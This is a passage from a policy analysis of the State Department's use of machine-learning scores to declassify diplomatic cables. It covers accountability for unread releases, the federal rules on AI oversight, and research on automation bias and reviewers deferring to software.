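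The order may even treat a reviewer more harshly for wrongly withholding a cable than for wrongly declassifying one. A reviewer who negligently keeps a harmless cable secret has continued its classification in violation of the order. If a reviewer with proper authority declassifies a cable by mistake, its legal status has still changed, and the people who then read it are arguably not reading classified information. This is an interpretation of the wording, and an agency could still discipline the reviewer for the mistake under the clause that covers breaches of any other provision.

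Outside the order, however, federal criminal law can send people to prison for some unauthorised disclosures but has no comparable offence of keeping too much secret. The order's training requirement reflects this imbalance, since staff must learn about the criminal penalties for failing to protect classified information. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper proposes financial penalties for senior leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and rewards for staff who successfully challenge a classification. Her proposal implies that the present sanctions do little to discourage secrecy. But she is arguing for reform, and she doesn't base her case for penalties on a count of how often agencies punish either kind of error.

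The penalties don't need to be unequal for reviewers to lean towards withholding, because a wrongful release is much easier to notice. Take an invented reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame. The penalty is the same for either error, but one wrongful release in 10 comes to light, compared with one wrongful withholding in 1,000. If p is the chance that a cable is exempt, the reviewer withholds it when

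$$p \times \frac{1}{10} > (1-p) \times \frac{1}{1000}$$

This is true for any p above about 0.01. The reviewer would keep a cable secret even if it had a 98% chance of being harmless.

Suppose software advises the reviewer. If it recommended release, the reviewer can say that the software cleared the cable, and the penalty for a wrongful release falls to a tenth of what it was without the software. If it recommended exemption and the reviewer overrode it, the penalty for a wrongful release doubles. The penalty for wrongful withholding stays the same.

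| Machine's advice | Relative penalty for a wrongful release | Reviewer withholds if chance exempt exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| Release | 0.1 | 9% |
| Exempt | 2 | 0.5% |

Suppose a reviewer thinks a cable has a 3% chance of being exempt. He would withhold it if he had no advice but release it if the machine recommended release, even though his estimate would still be 3%. This shift might be welcome if reviewers had been too secretive before.

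All of this is inferred from incentives. The State Department's figures offer a partial test, and they don't fit a reviewer who decides mainly out of fear of blame. Reviewers rejected more than 350 of the model's proposed exemptions for 1998, and each rejection exposed them to blame for releasing a cable that the model had recommended withholding. They may have been confident that the cables were harmless, or not expected anyone to trace a bad release back to them. It would take an experiment to find out whether a release recommendation changes what people decide.

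### Whether anyone can answer for an unread record

One argument holds that batch approval leaves nobody accountable for the individual cable. It runs as follows:

1. A person answers for a decision only if he or she could understand it and change it.
2. The official who signs for an unread batch could do neither for a given cable in it.
3. So that official doesn't answer for the cable, and since nobody else decided on it, nobody does.

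The second premise needs qualifying, because State's reviewers can open any cable in any group, so the signatory can stop a particular release. But the signatory has no reason to use that power on one cable out of 97,000. Explaining the model would not help much either. With a simple model, a data scientist could list the words that produced a score of 0.03, but the list would explain why the cable resembled harmless ones, not whether it was safe to print the informant's name.

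The first premise is more open to dispute. Bovens's definition doesn't require an actor to have understood the decision. Ministers answer to parliaments for mistakes by officials they have never met, and sometimes resign over them. A defender of the argument could reply that such a resignation is a political ritual and that it is unfair to blame someone for what he couldn't have known. That is a reasonable view of blame, but the premise is about accountability, and an official can owe an explanation without deserving punishment.

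The main reply is that officials answer for the procedure. They chose the threshold, decided how many cables to check and accepted the error rate, and they can explain and change each of these choices. A congressional hearing on the informant's case would test how much that accountability covers.

Suppose first that the embassy had typed "strictly protect" after the informant's name, as American diplomats often did, and nobody had searched the release group for that phrase. The committee can ask the official why not. The search would have taken minutes and the danger was obvious, so the official has no good answer, and a reprimand or dismissal would be fair even if no one had read the cable.

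Suppose instead that the cable was the one from the earlier example, in which only someone who had seen an old newspaper could identify the friend at the ministry. The department searched for every protective phrase, set a strict threshold for cables reporting private conversations, and had experts check a large blind sample. The official can defend the procedure quite well, but when the committee asks why anyone thought this particular cable was safe to release, the official can truthfully answer only that nobody considered the question.

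A reviewer who had read the cable might also have missed the danger, but the committee could have asked what the reviewer had noticed and then changed the guidance or the training. Even from a poor excuse, such as "I took him for a public official", the committee would have learned something about the mistake.

So the reply works for careless design but not for the judgement on a single record. Whether that gap matters depends on what the record contains. Few people would insist that someone answer personally for the decision on a cable about fishing quotas, but it is much harder to tell an informant's family that the error rate was within the target. This is a good reason to have a person read any cable that reports a confidential conversation, whatever its score. The gap existed before the software, because reviewers never reached some cables, but nobody claimed that those cables had been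 assessed.

Officials can answer for the procedure only if the agency records who approved the threshold, what error rate that person accepted and which kinds of cable the tests covered. Otherwise the data scientists can truthfully say that they followed the reviewers' guidance, the reviewers that they never saw the cable, and the manager that the sample looked fine.

### The moral crumple zone

The committee might also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human is held responsible for the failure of a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it.

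Elish's main cases come from nuclear power and aviation. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an indicator light misled the operators about whether a valve had closed, yet much of the blame fell on the operators. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings and lost control, and public accounts focused on their errors. People did make mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that the design of the system had made those mistakes more likely.

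There is no documented case of this kind in declassification, and the comparison with a pilot in a stall is loose because a reviewer has far more time. The most likely case would involve a reviewer who worked on the quality-control sample. Suppose he checked 500 releases and approved them all, but an informant's name turned up in an unread cable from the same batch. His initials would be on the form that cleared the batch, although he had never seen the cable and had no say in the threshold or the sample size.

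State attributed the disagreement over 405 proposed exemptions to its reviewers rather than to the retrained model, which shows how an organisation might come to fault its people first. State may well have been right, and nothing suggests that anyone suffered as a result. But an agency that has publicly promoted its software has some interest in finding that the people were wrong.

The opposite could also happen, with officials calling a bad release a computer error so that nobody has to answer for it. Which happens will depend partly on what the agency said beforehand. State has told the public that human experts exercise "final judgment". If an informant's name appeared in a released cable that nobody had read, people who believed that statement would look for the expert who had judged it safe, and they would find a reviewer more easily than whoever chose the threshold.

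## Which rules and outside bodies check the programme

To avoid blaming the wrong person for releasing the informant's name, a congressional committee would have to reconstruct how the State Department cleared the cable. It could do so only if the department had kept the right records, which is more likely if a rule or an outside body required them.

### What an investigator would need

An investigator would first want a record for each cable, including those nobody read. Here is an invented example of the record for the cable that named the informant.

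| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Retrained 1998 model | Which past decisions shaped the score |
| Score | 0.07 | How strongly the model favoured release |
| Release threshold | 0.10 | Whether the release followed the procedure |
| Human action | None | Whether a reviewer saw the cable |
| Batch approval | Name, office and date | Who accepted the risk |

The record should include the threshold because State's slides list it as 0.10 in one place and 0.01 in another. If it was 0.10, the department released this cable as planned, and the committee should question whoever chose the threshold. If it was 0.01, the cable should have gone to a reviewer, and the committee should ask why it didn't.

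Recording the model version matters if the department has to recall a batch. If an audit found a fault in the retrained 1998 model, reviewers could use the record to recheck only the roughly 37,000 cables that this model had newly cleared, which would take the old team four or five months. Without the record, they would have to recheck all 97,000 unread releases, which would take nearly a year.

The department would also have to keep each version of the model so that an auditor could score the cable again. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) calls an AI system "closed" if its behaviour changes only when developers or administrators modify it, so that identical inputs produce consistent outputs. State's model seems to fit, because the data team retrains it between runs. A chatbot that can give different answers to the same question would be harder to audit.

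Existing rules on federal records may not guarantee any of this. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports National Archives guidance that exempts AI used for "personal convenience" from the rules on keeping records. That exemption is unlikely to cover a score that leads to the release of a secret cable, but rules on keeping records do little if the agency never created the right ones. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to document their use of AI. This is especially relevant when no one has read the cable, because the model's score may be the only assessment that anyone can examine later.

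Pentagon teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule doesn't cover declassification decisions, but it shows that the department considers this kind of record practical.

An agency also needs to set separate limits in advance for wrongful releases and wrongful withholdings, and say what it will do if a check finds that errors exceed them. When reviewers rejected far more of the proposed exemptions than expected, the State Department itself concluded that the reviewers had misread the guidance. If a rule had required an independent auditor to review any gap that large, someone with no stake in the model would have decided whether the model or the reviewers were at fault.

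The auditor would need a security clearance and access to the disputed cables. The agency would also need a named official who is responsible for each threshold, a way for outsiders to contest a decision, and the power to hold or re-review a batch. It can use that power most easily before the cables reach the National Archives. The delay in transferring them frustrates historians, but it gives the department time to find mistakes.

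### The budget office's rules for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets detailed rules on how federal agencies should oversee AI. A White House list of the office's memoranda up to late June 2026 shows no successor. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still refers to M-25-21 in its revised AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

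The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or certain other interests. Those interests include "information marked as sensitive or classified by the Federal Government".

State's cable model appears to meet this definition of high-impact AI for the 97,000 unread cables, because its score was the principal basis for declassifying them. The definition may not cover the undecided cables, where the score only determined that a reviewer would read them. Under the memorandum, AI can contribute to a decision without being its principal basis. A human signature doesn't stop the model from being high-impact, because the definition applies with or without human oversight.

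The table compares what an investigator would need with what the memorandum requires for high-impact AI.

| Need | Requirement in M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Record for each document | Processes for tracing results "where possible", but no log of each decision |
| Error limits | Testing before and during use, but no maximum error rate |
| Named owner | A signature from the person who accepts the risk |
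| Independent audit | A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development |
| Way to contest a decision | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Recall | A duty to stop using AI that doesn't comply, but no general duty to re-examine its past decisions |

The memorandum does not require a person to read every record. It requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", which leaves the agency considerable discretion. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. This exemption could matter a great deal because State was still calling its programme a pilot in March 2025, after using it on more than 120,000 unreviewed cables.

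The duty to stop using a non-compliant tool also fits declassification poorly. If State switched off its model shortly before the automatic deadline, it could release more exempt cables unread. A useful fail-safe would need extra reviewers or a lawful extension of the deadline.

Probably none of this applies to State, because the memorandum doesn't cover AI used as a component of a national security system. The statute that defines the term includes any system that an agency always protects under the rules for classified information. A system that stores and scores Secret cables almost certainly qualifies. The memorandum therefore excludes the systems that normally hold classified information, even though it treats that information as important enough to justify strict controls on AI. It also exempts intelligence agencies from the high-impact requirements, so those requirements wouldn't apply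 to the CIA's declassification tools even without the first exclusion.

The exclusion for national security systems would not cover a tool that redacts unclassified documents. According to Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, US Customs and Border Protection plans to have Google's AI tools recommend redactions in documents requested under FOIA, the freedom-of-information law, and have staff review the recommendations. The memorandum covers this tool, although whether it counts as high-impact is open to argument. Using AI to redact ordinary border paperwork could therefore be subject to stricter AI rules than using it to review Secret cables.

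State could choose to follow the memorandum anyway. DHS, for example, applies its own AI policy to national security systems and to its intelligence offices. MeriTalk reports that this policy requires human oversight of high-impact uses. An earlier version also required it whenever the department used AI for significant or final decisions. The new version lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, if the officer documents the reasons and the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. An internal rule like this depends heavily on how willing one official is to grant exceptions.

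### National security policy

The June 2026 presidential order on national security AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Checking samples and recalling bad batches would fit that definition well. But the memorandum doesn't mention declassification, set an error limit or require a person to approve individual decisions.

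It does say that commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable. In context, this refers to obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Those obligations might cover an informant's privacy if he were an American citizen, but the passage is mainly about how the government treats its own citizens.

The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a more detailed policy on governing AI in these systems. They do not appear to have published it by early October. The policy is supposed to be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If it copies that memorandum's definition of high-impact AI, State's model could become subject to independent review and signed acceptance of risk, but the model might still be exempt if the policy leaves classified information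 out of the definition.

The committee's main work may influence the rules it writes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established it to coordinate cyber defences for national security systems, and its defence and intelligence members act through their chief information officers. These officers are well placed to write rules on system security, but declassification would also require them to consider whether a secure system is recommending the wrong records for release.

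The previous administration's guidance was more specific. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) identified prohibited and high-impact uses and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind it, along with the associated guidance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 contains no comparable framework for protecting people's rights. That describes the text fairly, although the missing policy could fill part of the gap. Even the 2024 framework might not have treated declassification as high-impact.

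### The oversight office's notice on classified information

ISOO, which supervises the classification system, would be the most natural source of rules for State's model. Its March 2026 notice covers the narrower problem of how to protect classified information when agencies put it into AI systems.

The notice bars staff from entering classified information into any AI system that connects to the internet, relies on infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connects to an environment not accredited for such information. It advises agencies to consult their technical, security and classification staff before allowing classified information on an AI system. The ban would clearly cover a reviewer who pasted a Secret cable into a public chatbot, but not an official who released 97,000 unread cables on the advice of a model running on a secure network.

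A declassification tool has to meet these security requirements, like any AI system that handles secrets. But the notice doesn't cover confidence scores, thresholds or human approval of a machine's recommendations. ISOO's index lists it under classified and controlled information, while a 2025 notice about exemptions appears under "Declassification". The notice cites M-25-21 as one of its authorities, but that memorandum still doesn't apply to the national security systems it expressly excludes.

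The Information Security Oversight Office acknowledges that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write guidance for it. The office could still issue a separate notice on AI recommendations to release or exempt records, without waiting for the national security policy. The notice could require agencies to log scores and report error rates.

### What AI inventories disclose

M-25-21 requires most agencies to list their uses of AI every year and publish a version of the list. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The State Department is not, but the memorandum doesn't require it to list AI used as part of a national security system. The department could therefore leave the cable model out of its inventory and still comply, even though it has described the model at public meetings.

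An investigator also might not find what they need in an inventory entry. The memorandum leaves the details to separate instructions from the budget office. A description of a tool's purpose and supplier would not show which records people read or how many sensitive ones the tool missed. Agencies must publish summaries of waivers from the high-impact requirements, which could be more useful, but a tool outside those requirements doesn't need a waiver.

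The Washington Post found public documents about the customs redaction tool on the code-sharing site GitHub. Engadget reports that the agency expected to use the tool on more than a tenth of its FOIA requests, or about 100,000 to 140,000, by the end of September. The documents list faster processing and "accurate and complete" information after staff review as expected benefits. These details give readers some idea of the scale, but they leave out how often staff reject the tool's recommendations and how many necessary redactions it misses, which readers would also need to know.

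A FOIA specialist at the University of Florida warned in the same report that AI could become a powerful tool for secrecy. An overcautious tool could black out too much text, and busy staff might not restore it. But a person who receives a heavily redacted document at least knows that information was withheld, and can object.

### How requesters contest a withholding

Anyone who wants a classified cable can request mandatory declassification review, which requires the agency to examine that particular document. The agency that originated the information decides whether to declassify it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The requester can then appeal within the agency, and after that to the interagency appeals panel, which also approves agencies' exemptions. The panel can reach a different conclusion, but its queue is long and an appeal may take years.

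A requester can also sue under FOIA. The agency then has to justify the withholding to a federal court, and the judge can inspect the document in private. Many of these suits fail because courts generally defer to officials on what would damage national security, but the agency usually still needs an official to explain under oath why the information should stay secret.

These procedures work reasonably well against a mistaken machine recommendation because the requester doesn't have to understand the model. If State had exempted a harmless cable because the embassy's name raised its score, the requester could argue that the contents don't meet the legal standard, and a person would have to review them again. The score might help to show how the error arose, but the requester could win without seeing it.

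The main limitation is that someone has to know or guess that the document exists. Historians can often work this out from references in other records. A wrongly withheld cable that nobody has heard of may remain secret until its next automatic review.

### Why a wrongful release has no comparable challenger

Before release, the informant doesn't know that a diplomat's cable names him, or that a model has given the cable a score of 0.07. He has no decision to appeal and gets no notice that he could object. He learns of the error once a newspaper prints his name, but an appeal can't make his name secret again.

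Companies whose commercial secrets the government holds have more protection. Agencies generally notify a company before releasing information it supplied in confidence, and the company can file a reverse-FOIA suit to prevent disclosure. Giving a similar warning to every person named in an old cable would be impractical, and sometimes dangerous because a letter from the American embassy could expose an informant as effectively as the cable itself.

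Another agency, such as the CIA, is the most likely to challenge a declassification decision, but only if someone at State recognises that agency's information and refers the passage to it. The CIA also has no particular reason to protect an embassy's own contact.

Government employees could sometimes object too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), people authorised to hold information can dispute its classification status through a classification challenge. An employee might try to use this procedure against a mistaken release, but its usual purpose is to contest unnecessary secrecy. The employee would also first have to notice the cable among tens of thousands that the department had chosen not to read.

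A cable that State's model proposes to exempt therefore gets much more scrutiny than one it proposes to release. A reviewer reads the exempted cable, and a requester can later ask the agency, the appeals panel or a court to reconsider it. A cable marked for release may get no scrutiny beyond a 2% chance of being sampled. This arrangement made more sense when reviewers read most records before releasing them, because that reading was the main protection for people named in the files. If an agency releases records unread, it needs to replace some of that protection, for example with an independent audit before the cables leave its control.

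### The Board, the historical committee and Congress

The Public Interest Declassification Board could ask whether State has done this. The President appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint the other four, so it is more independent than an office inside State. It examines problems across the classification system and receives briefings from agencies, but it can only advise. At Congress's request, it also reviews particular records and recommends to the President whether to declassify them.

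The Board held eight closed sessions in 2025 and heard about AI for declassification or related reviews at two of them. In May, the University of Maryland laboratory working with the Defense Department described tests of several models on real data. The laboratory hoped to apply the technology to FOIA requests, manuscripts by current and former officials, and information that the government wants to share with other countries. In July, the CIA demonstrated several tools that speed up its declassification work. The Board's annual report gives no error rates or thresholds for any of these models or tools, and it doesn't mention State's cable model. Members may have heard more in private, but an outsider couldn't check any of the tools from the published account.

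The Board's priorities also make it more likely to look for excessive secrecy. Its main campaign in 2025 was for the release of the 9/11 records, and it plans further work on overclassification. This work is useful, but to check a release model, the Board would also have to look for secrets released by mistake. It would need money and staff to do so. The Board has asked for stable, dedicated funding and currently relies on support from ISOO, whose director serves as its executive secretary.

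Officials have given the State Department's Historical Advisory Committee more specific information when questioned, including that the software is weak at finding referrals. Asking such questions regularly could have shown whether the software's performance changed as the department moved on to records from later years. But it isn't clear whether the committee has met since the department cancelled its meetings in late 2025.

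Congress has more power than either body. It can hold hearings, request documents and change the law, and under some procedures it has the final say on declassifying intelligence. It already has more oversight of releases of nuclear information, since the Kyl-Lott amendment requires regular reports on accidental disclosures. Congress could require a similar report on machine-recommended releases, giving each year's agreement rates, the number of exempt cables later found among the releases and the name of the official who approved the threshold.

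## What deference is and how it is measured

Deference means adopting a machine's recommendation because the machine made it, rather than because one's own examination supports it. An agreement rate can't show whether reviewers deferred. In their second check of the 1998 releases, State Department reviewers agreed with the software 99.5% of the time, but they could have reached that figure either by reading every cable carefully or by approving whatever the software recommended.

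Suppose the software correctly recommends releasing a harmless cable about a fisheries meeting, and four reviewers approve the release.

- Anna reads the cable and decides to release it before she looks at the recommendation. She agrees with the software but hasn't deferred to it.
- Ben reads the cable and can't decide whether a remark about quotas would still annoy the neighbouring country. He knows that the software did better than reviewers on such remarks in blind tests, so he follows it. This is justified reliance. He defers, but he has evidence that the software is the better judge of this point.
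- Carol sees the word "release" on her screen and approves without reading.
- Dan is convinced that nothing from this embassy is ever secret. He accepts the recommendation because it fits what he expected, and would have ignored the opposite one. Researchers call this selective adherence.

The department's records would show four people agreeing with a correct recommendation. To tell them apart, someone would have to see what they do when the software is wrong. The table gives two such tests. In one, the software recommends exempting the fisheries cable, and in the other, it recommends releasing a cable that plainly names an informant.

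| Reviewer | Fisheries cable, software recommends exemption | Informant cable, software recommends release |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Releases | Exempts |
| Ben | Exempts | Exempts |
| Carol | Exempts | Releases |
| Dan | Releases | Releases |

Only Anna decides both cables correctly. Carol shows automation bias, which is deference that leads to error, on both. Ben shows it on the fisheries cable, but his decision was reasonable given what he knew, so a count of such errors doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless. Dan's decision to release the informant's name matches the software's output, but he would probably have released it without any software.

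*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. A reviewer who overlooks an informant's name because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) calls algorithm aversion.

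### Measuring the effect of advice

Measuring deference requires some wrong advice and a comparison group of reviewers who get no advice. In a hypothetical experiment, two groups of reviewers, assigned at random, judge the same 1,000 cables, 100 of which are exempt from declassification. One group works without the software. The other sees a software recommendation to release every cable, which is wrong for the 100 exempt ones.

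| | Working alone | With release advice |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt cables wrongly released | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Harmless cables wrongly exempted | 90 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 89.0% | 93.3% |
| Ability to tell cables apart (d′) | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| Leaning towards release (c) | 0.22 | 0.81 |

The advised group accepted wrong advice to release 40% of the exempt cables. Reviewers working alone released 20% of the same cables, so the advice accounts for only half of the advised group's errors. Without the unaided group, a researcher would have attributed all of these errors to the software.

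The advice also raised overall accuracy, because it prevented 63 needless exemptions and caused 20 wrongful releases. Accuracy counts both errors equally, but the advice was a net benefit only if a wrongful release is less than about three times as bad as a needless exemption (63 divided by 20).

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people find a target among other things. It separates sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), from the criterion, c, which is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. Here the target is an exempt cable:

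$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

H is the share of exempt cables that reviewers exempt, and F is the share of harmless cables that they exempt. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. For the group working alone, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = (1.28 − 0.84)/2 = 0.22. A positive c means reviewers lean towards release.

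With advice, d′ hardly changes but c rises to 0.81. These reviewers could still tell exempt cables from harmless ones about as well as before, but they wanted stronger evidence before exempting one. If they had stopped reading properly, d′ would have fallen. For example, reviewers who caught 40 of the 100 exempt cables and wrongly exempted 54 harmless ones would have a d′ of 1.30, but their overall accuracy would be 88.6%, almost the same as that of the group working alone.

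*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses d′ and c to compare two designs of decision aid, and warns that people can perform equally well with both but make different kinds of error with each. Participants with expertise were also affected.

The same theory can describe how people treat the advice itself. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the person has to detect whether a recommendation is correct, and the leaning is a general tendency to accept or reject recommendations. If the AI is more accurate than the person, a leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy. But in a quality check like State's, which is meant to find the software's mistakes, the same leaning makes reviewers more likely to miss them.

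Researchers can also measure deference by asking for an answer, showing the advice and asking again. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 divided by 560.

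That rate probably understates how easily the experts were misled. Experts could only be talked out of a correct answer when their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, but the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If, for example, experts with a correct first answer received wrong advice 150 times, they gave way in a quarter of those cases. Pathologists also usually estimate a visible quantity, whereas a declassification reviewer has to predict whether a disclosure would cause harm. Asking for a first answer may itself reduce deference, since Carol would have had to open the cable to give one.

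Review software can easily log the time a person spends on each record, but time alone is weak evidence of deference. An experienced reviewer may clear a routine cable about a trade fair in seconds, while a bored one may leave a page open for five minutes without reading it. Time is more informative if researchers compare records where the AI's advice was right with records where it was wrong. If reviewers spend no longer on the records with wrong advice, they may not have noticed the errors.

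### Why rare errors are hardest to catch

Experiments usually contain far more targets than people meet at work, because otherwise there would be too few to count. This can make reviewers look better than they are, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

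In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. A vote cancels out scattered mistakes, but if most people miss the same kind of cell, the majority will miss it too.

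The exempt cables that State's reviewers look for are rarer still. The reviewers objected to only about one in 200 cables in the second sample of releases. The software sorts most of the exempt cables out of the release group, so reviewers checking that group have even less reason to expect one. They might miss more exempt cables than before, even if they never saw the software's recommendations.

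Most research attributes the prevalence effect to a change in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can still recognise a rare target but want more evidence before they report one. The paper also describes evidence that the effect depends on feedback. In one set of experiments on identifying cancerous cells, novices and experts became more reluctant to report a rare target when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Without feedback, their criterion didn't change significantly. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even began to count more things as targets as real ones became rarer.

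This could make declassification reviewers less prone to the effect than airport screeners, because nobody tells a reviewer after each cable whether it was truly exempt. But the software's recommendation may work like feedback. A reviewer who judges a cable harmless and then sees a matching recommendation gets the same steady confirmation, whether or not the judgment is correct.

Attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and concluded, in the words of their title, that "low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering". Psychologists call the ability to stay alert through a dull task vigilance, and anyone would find it hard to maintain while clicking "declassify" 200 times between exemptions. But most of these experiments use pictures that a person can search in seconds. Reading a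 diplomat's account of a quarrel between ministers may hold attention better, but it also demands more knowledge, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in declassification review.

Even an alert reviewer has to contradict a system that is nearly always right. Suppose she checks 1,000 cables proposed for release, of which five are exempt from declassification. She catches four of the five but also objects to 3% of the harmless cables, or about 30. Only four of her 34 objections are correct. If her supervisor overrules the other 30, she will learn to object less often, even if she has no fear of blame, and some of the objections she drops may be correct.

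*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes a similar drawback of a good model. Participants looked for target letters in pictures on which a mock model had marked its finds with boxes. As the model's accuracy rose, participants became faster and more accurate overall, but they also accepted more of the boxes drawn around the wrong letter. When the model was poor, participants who noticed searched more thoroughly. If reviewers behave the same way, each improvement in the software will leave fewer errors but make reviewers more likely to miss those that remain.

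### Officials and algorithms elsewhere in government

Outside declassification, many laws assume that officials can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green examined 41 documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. The policies then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt and by shifting the blame for its errors from agency leaders to front-line staff.

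Two of Green's examples show people trusting an algorithm too much in one case and too little in the other. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Green's evidence therefore better supports the claim that people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong than the claim that they always defer to it.

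The judges are closer to declassification reviewers than the police are, since judges and reviewers both decide whether to follow a recommendation to release and could face blame if the release causes harm. But a judge sees the defendant's case and may soon hear of a new crime, while a reviewer may never learn that a released cable harmed someone. The police were matching faces, a task with a definite answer that officers can check by identifying the person.

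Green also cites a study that goes against his general conclusion, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors when using its risk scores to help decide which families to investigate. The study also reviews earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance, while having to answer to others reduces it. Declassification is complex, the volume of cables creates time pressure, and few reviewers have to justify an individual release. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also describes the evidence on human oversight as mixed.

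Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in two experiments on public-sector decisions. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias in either experiment. But when they varied the teachers' ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency was about as strong for predictions from the algorithm as for those from the expert.

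These results count against the idea that people trust a machine more than they would trust a person. But reviewers could still defer to both, accepting a colleague's recommendation as readily as the software's. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a group that received no prediction. Selective adherence may be the more relevant finding for declassification. If a model scores a cable from Cairo higher because reviewers exempted many such cables in the past, a reviewer who already expects Cairo cables to be exempt could take the score as a reason to stop looking. But the effect may not carry over, because a cable has no ethnic background and expectations about an embassy may be partly justified.

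People may not notice even large errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people monitored an algorithm's predictions of how well others had performed, and could adjust them. They adjusted 64% of the predictions with small errors but only 60% of those with large ones (at least 26 percentiles), and they made smaller corrections to the large errors. This gives an agency reason to doubt that reviewers who miss minor problems will still catch serious ones. However, the monitors couldn't see the true performance, whereas a reviewer can open a cable and find an informant's name in it.

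### Averages across many experiments

The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on its task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). In tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as declassification does, the loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

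The loss does not seem to show that people defer too much. The combination of people and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one task, identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Participants would have scored 73% by always deferring, but they rejected correct advice more often than they rejected wrong advice. In a task with pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help.

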